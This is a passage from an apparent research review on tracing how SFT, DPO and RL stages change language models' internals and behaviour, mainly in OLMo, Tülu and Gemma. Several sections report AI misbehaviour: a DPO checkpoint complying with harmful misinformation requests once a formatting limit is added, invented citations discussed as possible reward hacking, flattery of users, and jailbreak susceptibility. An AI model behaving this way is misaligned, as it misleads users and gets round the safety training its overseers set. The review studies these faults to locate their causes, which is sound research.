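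Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed a more general property through Tülu 3.1. They collected the last-layer activations for many inputs and asked over how many dimensions these activations spread. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Variance spread evenly over four directions gives an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

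The effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RL. Li and colleagues link the fall to a loss of exploration. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the RL-trained model solved more than the DPO checkpoint when each had 16 attempts, but fewer when each had 256.

To see how this reversal can happen, suppose that one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model solves half of the problems and the second model solves 28% on average. With 256 attempts, the first model still solves half, but the second model solves 99% on average.

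SFT and DPO raised effective rank in Tülu 3.1 but narrowed the outputs of OLMo 2. These findings are compatible because effective rank compares activations across different inputs, while the diversity studies compare answers to the same input. A model could distinguish many kinds of request and still give each one a predictable answer, so effective rank should not be treated as a measure of output diversity. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, and they did not intervene on the geometry of the activations to see whether exploration would change.

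### Judgements that models represent but do not report

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) comes closest to identifying a mechanism. It examines whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model uses that information in its answer. In one test, models judged whether German texts had been written by a human or an AI. In another, they judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

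Laubrock scored the answers with a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

For the authorship test, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text receives a stronger "AI" preference than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts that probability into standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the model ranks the texts at random, and a negative d′ means it tends to give human texts the stronger "AI" preference.

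The information needed for both judgements was available inside the models. Probes separated human from AI summaries of textbook chapters almost perfectly, with a typical d′ of 3.70, and separated true from false negated statements at or near the maximum of 4.54. The models' answers were often far worse:

| Judgement | Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship of textbook summaries | OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
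| Authorship of textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Negated statements | Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

In all five rows, nearly all of the change came with SFT, but the direction of the change depended on the judgement and the base model. SFT made OLMo 2 and Apertus worse at recognising AI text and much better at handling negation. The Olmo 3 base model already handled negation perfectly, perhaps because its pretraining included instruction data, and SFT made it somewhat worse.

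There were exceptions on other texts. Olmo 3 Instruct became worse at judging short chat messages only at the DPO stage, and Apertus's judgements of newspaper articles hardly changed at any stage. On the newspaper articles, Olmo 3's d′ was 0.60 in the base model, 0.08 after the SFT run that both branches share, and −0.28 after the further SFT run for Instruct. Comparing only the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint would attribute the combined drop from both runs to a single run.

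Because the releases include the training data, Laubrock could also look there for a possible cause. In OLMo 2's SFT data, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This difference fits the pattern of improvement and decline, but it is only a correlation. Laubrock then tested whether the data caused the pattern by training models on altered data.

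### Finding the change inside the network

One of the two methods Laubrock used to locate the changes was model stitching, which combines the first few layers of one checkpoint with the remaining layers of another. If the stitched model behaves like the checkpoint that supplied its first few layers, the weights in those layers are enough to produce the difference in behavior between the two checkpoints.

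For the textbook summaries, the early layers mattered most. An Apertus model with its first 8 of 32 layers from the base checkpoint and the rest from the SFT checkpoint had a d′ of 0.59, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. In OLMo 2, replacing only the base model's first six layers with SFT layers was enough to produce the full decline. For negation, the middle layers mattered most. OLMo 2 kept the improvement when its first 8 layers came from the base model, but lost it when the first 16 did.

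However, stitched models can behave unlike either parent. When the first 8 layers of Apertus came from the SFT checkpoint and the rest from the base, d′ was −0.50, much worse than the SFT model's −0.04. Laubrock therefore treats stitching as evidence of which weights can carry a change, not of where the model computes it.

Activation patching shows where in the prompt the change is. Both checkpoints read the same prompt, and the researcher replaces one model's activations at chosen positions and one layer with the other model's. The share of the change that this transfers is

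(d′ after patching − d′ of recipient) / (d′ of donor − d′ of recipient)

At layer 16, swapping the activations on the textbook summary had almost no effect, but swapping those on the question and the answer cue after it transferred the whole difference between the base and SFT models, in both directions and in both families. SFT seems to have changed how the later positions take up information from the text. In Apertus, though, the text positions carried part of the change in the lower layers.

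OLMo 2 and Apertus both improved on negation at the SFT stage, but in different ways. In OLMo 2, transferring the SFT model's activations on the statement alone produced 82% of the improvement at layer 12, raising the base model's d′ from 0.34 to 2.59, compared with 3.09 for the SFT model on the same statements. In Apertus, activations on the statement transferred at most 23% of the improvement, while activations after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10.

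In that test the question came before the statement, so it might have affected how OLMo 2 processed the statement. When Laubrock put the statement first, the statement's activations at layer 12 still transferred 75% of the improvement. SFT had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, even before the model has received the question.

Laubrock also trained a probe to separate true from false statements without negation, then applied it to negated ones. In both base models, the probe scored false negated statements as truer than true ones. This suggests that the base models' error came from representing whether the city and country belong together without taking the "not" into account. After SFT, the probe ranked the negated statements correctly. The same behavioural repair at the same stage can thus involve different internal changes in two families, so the evidence supports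 "SFT repaired negation" better than any claim that SFT produced one particular mechanism for it.

### Which patterns recur?

In OLMo 2 7B, SFT caused the largest change in recall, the branching factor, the authorship of textbook summaries and negation. All of these results concern the same SFT run, so if that run was unusual, every one of them would be affected. Evidence from other model families is therefore more valuable. The clearest match is in Laubrock's judgements, where SFT also produced most of the change in Apertus and in the Think branch of Olmo 3.

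The results for diversity are less consistent. SFT reduced it most in OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 Think, but DPO did in OLMo 2 13B. In Olmo 3 Instruct, which stage reduced it most depends on whether you count the SFT run it shares with Think. The effects of later stages are even harder to predict. RL lowered the effective rank in Tülu 3.1, left recall unchanged in OLMo 2, and slightly raised diversity in Olmo 3 Think. The habits that *Chunky Post-Training* tracked through Tülu 3 also changed unpredictably at these stages.

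The Instruct branch also shows why "SFT" is too broad a category. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanations of its own answers help to predict its behaviour. Olmo 3's explanations became more helpful over post-training as a whole, in both the Think and Instruct branches and at both model sizes. But the second SFT run, on direct answers, made them less helpful than at the shared SFT checkpoint. The two SFT runs had opposite effects on both diversity and the helpfulness of explanations.

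### Dating a change without finding its cause

When a property changes between two checkpoints, researchers can trace the change to the stage between them. They can't tell which part of the stage was responsible, because stages differ in objective, data, amount of training and place in the sequence all at once. In Olmo 3 Think, SFT used about 2.3 million examples, DPO about 200,000 pairs and RL about 105,000 prompts. SFT also came first, when the model had the most to learn about the format of a conversation. A large change at SFT could be due to imitation as a training method, the content of the examples, or SFT being the first and largest stage.

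RL-Zero helps distinguish some of these possibilities because it runs RL first. It lost little diversity, so it's unlikely that any stage would have caused the collapse just by coming first. But RL-Zero also trained on far fewer prompts than SFT did, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation itself caused the collapse. It also doesn't show what would have happened to Olmo 3 Think if the institute had skipped SFT and kept everything else the same.

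Each release also contains only one run of each stage. A difference between OLMo 2's 7B and 13B models might therefore come from size, settings or chance, and the released checkpoints include no reruns to show how much results vary by chance.

Researchers who use these checkpoints often acknowledge the limits of their comparisons. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* calls its comparisons observational and says they do not isolate the effect of a training objective. Yang and colleagues present their comparison of DPO and PPO as a case study, not a general ranking of methods.

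The same problem arises even when a change is very large and has an obvious likely cause. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to checkpoints from three model families and found that the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources made the post-trained models invent far more of them. Reward could explain this, since an evaluator who doesn't check citations may prefer an answer with more of them. But a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply sources when asked, whether or not it knew any. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise the rate most where the temptation to invent was greatest, but the results did not support this. Naboulsi concludes that showing the reward was the cause would require changing it during training.

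## How can a change be traced to an objective or to data?

A researcher can find out which part of a stage caused a change by rerunning the stage with one thing altered. If a behaviour first appears at DPO, for example, the cause might be the contrast between better and worse responses, the content of those responses, or the SFT stage that came before. The researcher can remove each possible cause in turn and check whether the behaviour still appears.

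### Detecting an injected concept

The fullest experiment of this kind is in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which examines whether a model can report that someone has tampered with its activations. The test works as follows:

1. For a concept such as bread, the researchers record the model's activations at one layer on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words. The result is a vector for bread.
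2. They tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its network and ask whether it detects one. On injection trials they add a multiple of the vector to the activations at that layer, and on control trials they add nothing.
3. Another language model judges whether the answer claims a detection.

The score is the difference between two rates:

score = P(claims detection | injection) − P(claims detection | no injection)

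A model that always answers yes scores 0. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B reports a detection in about 40% of injection trials and 42% of control trials, so its reports don't distinguish the two. The chat version detects 38% of injections with no false positives.

Google hasn't released Gemma's intermediate checkpoints, so the researchers used OLMo-3.1-32B instead. Its SFT checkpoint scored −11.5 points, which means it claimed to detect an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. The DPO checkpoint scored +9.8 points and made almost no false claims, so the ability to detect injections first appears at DPO.

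### Which part of DPO mattered?

The researchers then trained new models for one epoch on 5,000 of OLMo's own preference pairs, updating only a low-rank adapter. All but one of these runs started from the SFT checkpoint.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| Another contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO on the base model, with no prior SFT | +8.4 |
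| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 |

Standard DPO and SFT on the preferred answers started from the same weights and used the same prompts, yet their scores differ by 28 points. DPO also uses the rejected answers, but SFT on those did no better, so exposure to the text can't explain the difference.

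The tie to the reference model can't explain the difference either, since DPO worked almost as well without it and adding a similar tie to SFT didn't help. The exact DPO formula isn't essential, because another loss that compares the two answers did equally well.

The shuffled run shows that the labels have to be consistent. At the start of training, DPO's update for a pair is proportional to

∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)

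Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the sign of the update, so if a coin toss decides which answer counts as better, the updates tend to cancel out. The run with these random labels still ended 12 points above the SFT checkpoint, but a model could gain 11.5 points just by no longer claiming detections. Only a score clearly above zero shows that a model can tell the two kinds of trial apart.

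The topic of the pairs mattered little. The researchers divided the data into eight domains, such as code, safety and mathematics. Leaving out any one of them gave scores from +8.3 to +14.2. Training on a single domain gave +3.8 to +14.9, with the weakest result from safety data alone. DPO's position after SFT wasn't essential either, since DPO also worked on the base model. (Olmo 3's base models had already seen instruction data in midtraining, so "no prior SFT" doesn't mean no assistant-like text.)

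The contrastive objective is therefore the best explanation, provided the labels consistently mark one kind of answer as better. The ability first appears at DPO, and DPO can produce it without SFT. But the final model might have had the ability even if the developer had skipped DPO, because RL also raises the probability of some responses at the expense of others. Testing this would require running OLMo's RL stage directly from the SFT checkpoint.

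### What the small runs leave open

The result depends on β, the constant that sets how tightly DPO holds the model to its starting point. The score was +5.8 with β at 0.01, +14.4 at 0.1 and −0.3 at 0.5. A test at 0.5 alone would have suggested that DPO doesn't produce the ability. The SFT runs all used one learning rate, so the evidence that SFT doesn't produce the ability is weaker than the evidence that DPO does.

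The paper reports no reruns with different random seeds, but the number of variants partly makes up for this. All three successful contrastive runs from the SFT checkpoint scored above +12, and that many similar results would be hard to get by chance. All three SFT runs scored below −13.

Gemma's ability is harder to explain. When the researchers applied DPO to its base model with OLMo's preference data, the best score was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat model. The β that worked best in OLMo gave a score of −4.9. The researchers suggest that Google's recipe includes stages or data they couldn't replicate. DPO may well have contributed to Gemma's ability, but this experiment explains only a small part of it.

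This matters because the researchers traced the mechanism in Gemma. They found "gate" features that favour the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injected concept activates many weak "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their values from control trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injection trials into control trials produced false reports of detection up to 25.1% of the time.

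The main gate responded much more weakly in Gemma's base model, so post-training seems to have developed it. But the evidence about DPO comes from OLMo, where nobody has traced this circuit. The claim "DPO produced the gate mechanism" therefore combines a stage from one model with a mechanism from another. To test it, someone could look for gates in the retrained OLMo models and check whether the gates matter after DPO but not after SFT on the same answers.

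### Tracing a behaviour to preference pairs

The introspection study mostly kept the data and changed the objective, whereas *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, kept the DPO objective and changed the data.

It studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B. The SFT checkpoint refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, with or without a 50-word limit. The DPO checkpoint refuses the plain request but complies 95% of the time when the user adds the word limit. The same kind of jump appeared across 120 real user prompts that combine a harmful request with a formatting instruction, and it was larger in OLMo 2 32B.

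To find the training pairs responsible, Goodfire computed two kinds of vector from the SFT checkpoint's activations, averaged over each response:

b = average over prompts of [h(DPO model's answer) − h(SFT model's answer)]

d = h(accepted response) − h(rejected response)

The vector b comes from 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied, and each training pair has its own vector d. Goodfire ranked the 378,000 pairs by the cosine similarity between d and b. In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a harmful request, often with detailed formatting instructions, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused.

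A ranking only suggests a cause, so Goodfire changed the dataset and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint. It measured the result on the 120 prompts, which it hadn't used to build the vector.

| Change to the DPO data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four source models | 84% |

The first result is the clearest evidence that these pairs contributed to the behaviour, because the other two involve further changes. Swapping labels removes a push towards compliance and also adds one towards refusal, so the 78% overstates the effect of the original labels.

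Removing four source models probably deletes far more data than removing the 30,000 pairs, which are 8% of the dataset. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and if they all appeared equally often, about 37% of pairs would include at least one of any given four. The four models also differed depending on the ranking method, so this result is poor evidence against any particular model.

Goodfire compared its ranking with two others. One used GPT-5-mini to judge how much more toxic the accepted response was, and the other estimated each pair's influence from gradients. Both reduced the behaviour more than Goodfire's method when it removed the fewest pairs, but Goodfire's method reduced it most when it removed 30,000. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with Goodfire's method, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the vector. To build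 it, Goodfire sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction, from both checkpoints, or 3.2 million answers in total. The gradient method used the same 150 selected prompts as Goodfire's method, but the judge didn't need them.

Filtering didn't noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, though the model refused harmless requests slightly more often. Swapping labels lowered the mathematics score a little.

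These experiments show that the content of certain pairs matters when the objective is DPO, but not whether SFT on the same accepted responses would also have caused the fault. Another test by Goodfire suggests that part of the mechanism existed before DPO. Adding b to the SFT model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when a formatting instruction was present, so the SFT model could already produce the faulty behaviour when given this direction.

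Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents a method for predicting what DPO will teach a model before training starts. Its predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what models learned from the preference data (R² = 0.9). To test the method on a known cause, the researchers added mentions of goblins to some responses. DPO on this data made the model mention goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions, and the method could find the cause and correct it. The method was less successful with faults that were already in the data. It only partly reduced the number of invented web links, and couldn't fully remove a tendency to flatter users who proposed nonsensical physics.

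All of this requires the original data and the checkpoint from before the stage. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 (2026), which makes OLMo, that the reproducible pipeline let the team change one component and compare the result with the official checkpoints.

### When no particular examples are responsible

Filtering doesn't always work this well. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested it on Olmo 3's SFT stage. They trained an adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the Think branch's data, and looked at seven behaviours that became more common, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They then ranked the examples by several methods, including one modelled on Goodfire's, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

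Removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing the same number at random, except for refusal. Less than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model validate feelings less. Deleting every bold marker from the training text didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type.

In one experiment, measuring only the target behaviour would have made a failed training run look like a successful data filter. Removing examples chosen by a probe seemed to suppress references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model resembled the starting model on every other behaviour too and had hardly become an assistant.

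The ranking methods can find a cause when it's concentrated in one part of the data. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made 18.7% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing half the data lowered the rate to 13.9% when the removed examples were picked at random, 2.7% when they were picked with a probe, and zero when they were picked with a language-model judge.

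Specific SFT examples probably didn't teach the model most of the seven habits. Training on coding problems alone also brought them out, though some more weakly. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned several of them in midtraining, and that almost any assistant data makes it behave more consistently like an assistant. If so, SFT brought out the habits, but it makes little sense to ask which of its examples taught them.

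Refusal, by contrast, didn't increase with coding data alone, but it did when the researchers added back the examples most closely associated with it. The fault in Goodfire's study also concerned refusal, so the best evidence that naturally occurring behaviours can be traced to particular examples comes only from refusal. Rosser and Lee used a small sample and an adapter, so filtering the full SFT dataset might work better.

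### Adding examples with a known lesson

Laubrock took the opposite approach and added examples. The checkpoint comparisons had suggested that SFT made OLMo 2 worse at telling AI texts from human ones, perhaps because the SFT data contained no examples of that task. To see whether such examples could change the answers, Laubrock trained adapters on the OLMo 2 7B base model under five conditions, with three seeds each. All five used the same 20,000 conversations, and four also included 1,994 judgements of German news texts.

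The added judgements were about who had written the text, and their labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that AI writes more formally. In a further condition, the judgements were about the topic instead. The table gives d′, the sensitivity measure introduced earlier, where 0 is chance.

| Texts in the test | Nothing added | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Topic question |
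|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Models trained on random labels are the fairest comparison, because they learned to answer the authorship question in the right format but had no valid rule to learn. The objective, conversations and amount of training were the same, so the improvement on newspaper articles and textbook summaries must come from what models learned from the correct labels.

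Training on correct labels also made the model worse than chance on chat messages. Laubrock plausibly suggests that the features that indicate AI authorship in news indicate human authorship in chat. To check this, Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the base model, before any fine-tuning, and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Simple classifiers based on word and character frequencies predicted the answers less well. The models trained on correct labels seem to have learned to use a signal that the base model already represented, even where it led to wrong answers.

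Probes on the text itself transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss, but probes at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, transferred much less well. In the upper third of the network, the loss at that position for newspaper articles was 2.09 with correct labels, 0.86 with random labels and 0.22 with nothing added. Random labels therefore changed the model's internals considerably but barely changed its answers.

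The study doesn't explain the decline that prompted it. OLMo 2's official SFT lowered d′ to about −0.5 on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but the condition with nothing added left it close to the base model's level. That condition used only 2% of the original conversations and updated only some of the weights. The decline could have come from the rest of the data, the larger weight changes or something else. The experiment shows that SFT data can determine whether a judgement improves or gets worse, but not that the missing examples caused OLMo 2's decline.

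### Comparing SFT and RL from a shared start

Isolating the objective is harder when comparing SFT with RL, because in RL the model generates its own training text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by training SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with the same dataset, updating all the weights in both cases.

SFT and RL both improved mathematics, but their effects elsewhere differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 before training, 30.1 after SFT and 76.1 after RL. Shi and colleagues attribute such differences solely to the training method. However, they also describe SFT as learning a teacher's full reasoning and RL as learning from outcomes, so the training text differed even though the problems were the same. SFT on the RL model's own correct answers would help show whether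 the damage came from imitation or from unfamiliar text.

Shi and colleagues also used crosscoders to compare the models' internals, and found that SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, while RL changed fewer. Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty used in these crosscoders can make shared features look specific to one model, so the number of new features is doubtful, although the same problem affects both SFT and RL.

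Their interventions give better evidence. They selected features that were more active in the RL model than in the base model on problems that only the RL model solved, across several tasks. Disabling these features made the RL model worse and amplifying them improved the base model, so the features do seem to help the RL model solve more problems. But the base model could already use them, so RL may have strengthened rather than created them. Showing that these features distinguish RL from SFT would also require the same interventions on the SFT model.

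Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, make a less controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and measured what share of the attention heads in its original circuit for the task remained in use. After two epochs, the share was 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL. According to their method section, RL continued from the SFT model. If so, they compared SFT with SFT plus RL, and RL must have restored part of the circuit, not just preserved it. But their graph shows both methods starting from 100%, as if each had begun with the original model. The paper's interpretation depends on which description is right.

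Some of the overlap would also be expected by chance, because these circuits contain about half of all the heads. In another of the paper's comparisons, the SFT circuit contained 46% of the heads and included 52% of the original circuit, only slightly more than the 46% expected from a random selection of the same size. The RL circuit contained 51% of the heads and included 68% of the original circuit, which is well above chance. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would show how much overlap to expect without any training.

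### A minimum design

An experiment that credits a mechanism to an objective or to data needs at least four things:

1. **The same start.** Every run begins with the same checkpoint, ideally the one that preceded the stage in the released model.
2. **One changed factor.** To test the objective, the researcher keeps the prompts, responses and amount of training fixed. To test the data, the researcher keeps the objective fixed and includes a control such as random labels or random removal. Each method also needs a reasonable search over its settings, since a badly chosen β can hide an effect.
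3. **Several seeds.** Each condition needs enough runs to show that the difference is larger than the variation between them.
4. **A test of the mechanism.** The researcher intervenes on the same components in every condition, as well as measuring the behaviour.

Comparing two conditions takes fewer runs than comparing one condition with its base model, which needs 19 reruns to reach 0.05. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* gives the relevant bound. If the condition makes no difference, the chance that n₁ runs of one kind and n₂ of another have completely separate ranges is at most

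p ≤ 2 n₁! n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

With four runs per condition, there are 70 ways to assign four of the eight results to the first condition, and only two of them give it the four highest or the four lowest. The bound is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. With three runs per condition, it is 2/20, or 0.1. Extra seeds help rule out chance, but not a difference in settings.

For the OLMo introspection result, a researcher could do four DPO runs and four runs of SFT on the preferred answers, all starting from the SFT checkpoint. The researcher would look for gate features in two of the DPO runs, then reset those features in the other two DPO runs and in the SFT runs. If this reduced detection in the DPO models, the gates would be part of the mechanism there. To conclude that the contrastive objective produced the gates, the researcher would also have to show that they were absent or had no such effect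 in the SFT runs and the starting checkpoint.

It would also help to check whether the retraining reproduces the change in the official model. The small DPO runs reproduced the change in OLMo's detection score, but Laubrock's background condition didn't reproduce the decline in authorship judgements. Without that check, an experiment can show what an objective or dataset can do, but not what happened in the released model.

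## What can be said about a model whose recipe stays secret?

Outsiders can't rerun a training stage whose data and settings are secret, so their evidence about it has to come from models with known recipes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the circuit that detects injected concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B, but it identified DPO as the stage responsible for detection in OLMo, whose recipe is known. A test of DPO on Gemma's base model connects the two findings. DPO closed only about 18% of the gap in detection score between that model and Google's chat model, and a gain that small could come from a different circuit.

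DPO could have produced Gemma's ability, but Google trained Gemma 3 partly by distillation, so the ability could instead have come from a teacher model. Part of Google's recipe also seems to have reduced detection. Removing the chat model's refusal direction raised its detection rate for weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false claims rose only from 0% to 7.3%. A simpler version of this removal improved Gemma's score by up to 58.2 points but OLMo's by at most 14.6. The two recipes seem to have hidden different amounts of the ability, so OLMo's scores at each stage are a poor guide to Gemma's training history.

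The finding that contrasting better and worse answers matters is easier to extend to other models. DPO improved detection in all five finished chat models tested, including Gemma, using pairs in which the better answer affirmed some counterpart of internal states and the worse one denied it. SFT on the same data did not reproduce the effect and often made models claim detections indiscriminately. But these runs started from finished chat models, so they don't show how Gemma first acquired the ability.

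### How known recipes bear on an unknown one

Suppose DPO can produce a certain mechanism, and a model with a secret recipe has that mechanism. How strongly this suggests that the recipe included DPO depends on how often the mechanism appears without it:

odds of DPO, given the mechanism = prior odds × P(mechanism | DPO) / P(mechanism | no DPO)

If 8 in 10 recipes with DPO produce the mechanism and 6 in 10 without DPO do too, finding the mechanism in a model raises the probability that its recipe included DPO from 50% to only 57%. If just 1 in 10 recipes without DPO produces it, the probability rises to 89%. An experiment showing that DPO is enough to produce the mechanism helps to estimate the rate for recipes with DPO. The rate for recipes without DPO matters equally, and estimating it takes experiments that leave DPO out.

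The recipes also have to resemble the secret one. The available ones, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, all come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among recipes from three unrelated developers would be.

### Two chat models from one base

Meta's Instruct model and Ai2's Tülu 3 both start from Llama-3.1-8B, so architecture and pretraining can't explain a difference between the two chat models. Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in at least one of them and shows by intervention that the base model lacks it.

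If Tülu and Meta's chat model both have the mechanism, the cause is probably something their recipes share, such as SFT on assistant-style answers or DPO. If the mechanism first appears in Tülu at DPO, DPO is a good candidate for Meta's model too, though Meta's SFT used different data and could have produced it earlier.

The two recipes aren't independent, either. Lambert and colleagues list 22 external models that wrote answers for Tülu's preference data, including Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Instruct, so Tülu may have picked up the mechanism from Meta's models. The preference data can't explain a mechanism already present at Tülu's SFT checkpoint. If the mechanism appears later, a researcher could test this explanation by rerunning DPO without the answers from Meta's models.

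If only Meta's model has the mechanism, Tülu's stages were not enough to leave it in the final model. The intermediate checkpoints are worth checking, since Tülu's SFT may have produced it before DPO removed it. If no Tülu checkpoint has it, SFT and DPO don't automatically produce it from this base. Meta's SFT and DPO remain possible causes, because they used different data, ran for six rounds and included model averaging.

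If only Tülu has the mechanism, a researcher can find the stage at which it appeared in Tülu. Meta's model may never have had it, or may have gained it in one round and lost it in another. Tülu's own DPO checkpoint is a much better comparison than Meta's model for testing whether Tülu's RL stage produced the mechanism. Meta's recipe had no RL stage, but Meta's model also differs from Tülu in many other ways.

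Refusal rates show how little a final score reveals about the path to it. On requests for misinformation from the safety benchmark HarmBench, Tülu refused 100% after SFT, 85.2% after DPO and 79.6% after RL. Meta's Instruct model refused 66.7%. Perhaps Meta's DPO also wore down a high refusal rate, but the model could just as well have refused two thirds of these requests after its first round of SFT and stayed there. (The percentages fit a set of 54 prompts, in which case Tülu's drop at the RL stage amounts to three answers.)

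Chance could also explain such gaps. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares six models for each of 25 data recipes on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The standard deviation was 3.5 points for the data recipe and 2.1 points for the random seed in post-training. Two models that differ only in that seed would typically be about √2 × 2.1, or 3 points, apart. In 23% of comparisons between one model from each of two recipes, the order was the reverse of the recipes' six-model averages. Meta and Ai2 each released one model at this size, so a gap of a few points between them is weak evidence that their recipes differ.

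Some gaps are larger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, generated 1.6 million short exchanges between descendants of Llama-3.1-8B and counted replies that contained hedging phrases. Meta's model hedged 11 to 18 percentage points more often than the final Tülu model, depending on which model it was replying to. Tülu's RL stage changed the rate by at most 2 points. The paper defines a recipe as a bundle of algorithm, data, curation and output format, and acknowledges that its design doesn't separate them. The comparison therefore shows that Meta's recipe as a whole leads to more hedging, but not which part is responsible.

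### Do studies of many pairs separate the methods?

Comparing more models would help if the training method varied independently of everything else. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of a base model and a "thinking" model that reasons at length. Four of the thinking models came from RL, four from SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, and one from SFT followed by RL. The researchers tried to rebuild each thinking model's advantage inside its base model:

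1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.
2. For each category, training finds a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.
3. The base model then solves new problems. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the thinking model's activations select a category, and its vector steers the base model.

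The score for this hybrid is

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76% for the RL pairs and 11% for the SFT pairs. Averaging their SFT results over all three mathematics tests gives 8%. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while SFT on a teacher's reasoning teaches it new ones.

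However, all four RL models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, and all four SFT models are DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. Method and recipe therefore coincide. Only one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, appears with more than one method:

| Thinking model | Training | Recovery, GSM8K | Recovery, MATH500 | Recovery, Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
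| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

These three models are the same size and reach similar accuracy, so neither factor explains the gap. The training text might explain it, because R1-Distill learned from another model's reasoning and ORZ from its own. SFT on ORZ-32B's own correct answers would again help separate the effect of the text from the effect of the method. Venhoff and colleagues also accept that low recovery may just mean their training failed to find good vectors.

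QwQ-32B went through RL, yet it looks like the SFT model on this test. Low recovery in a model with a secret recipe therefore wouldn't show that its developer had skipped RL.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, avoids differences between base models by comparing seven released descendants of Llama-3.1-8B. The method, first-divergence cross-patching, lets the base model and a descendant continue the same prompt until they choose different tokens. It then joins the lower layers of either model to the upper layers of either model, which gives four combinations. For each combination, Zhou computes

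Y = (score of the descendant's token) − (score of the base model's token)

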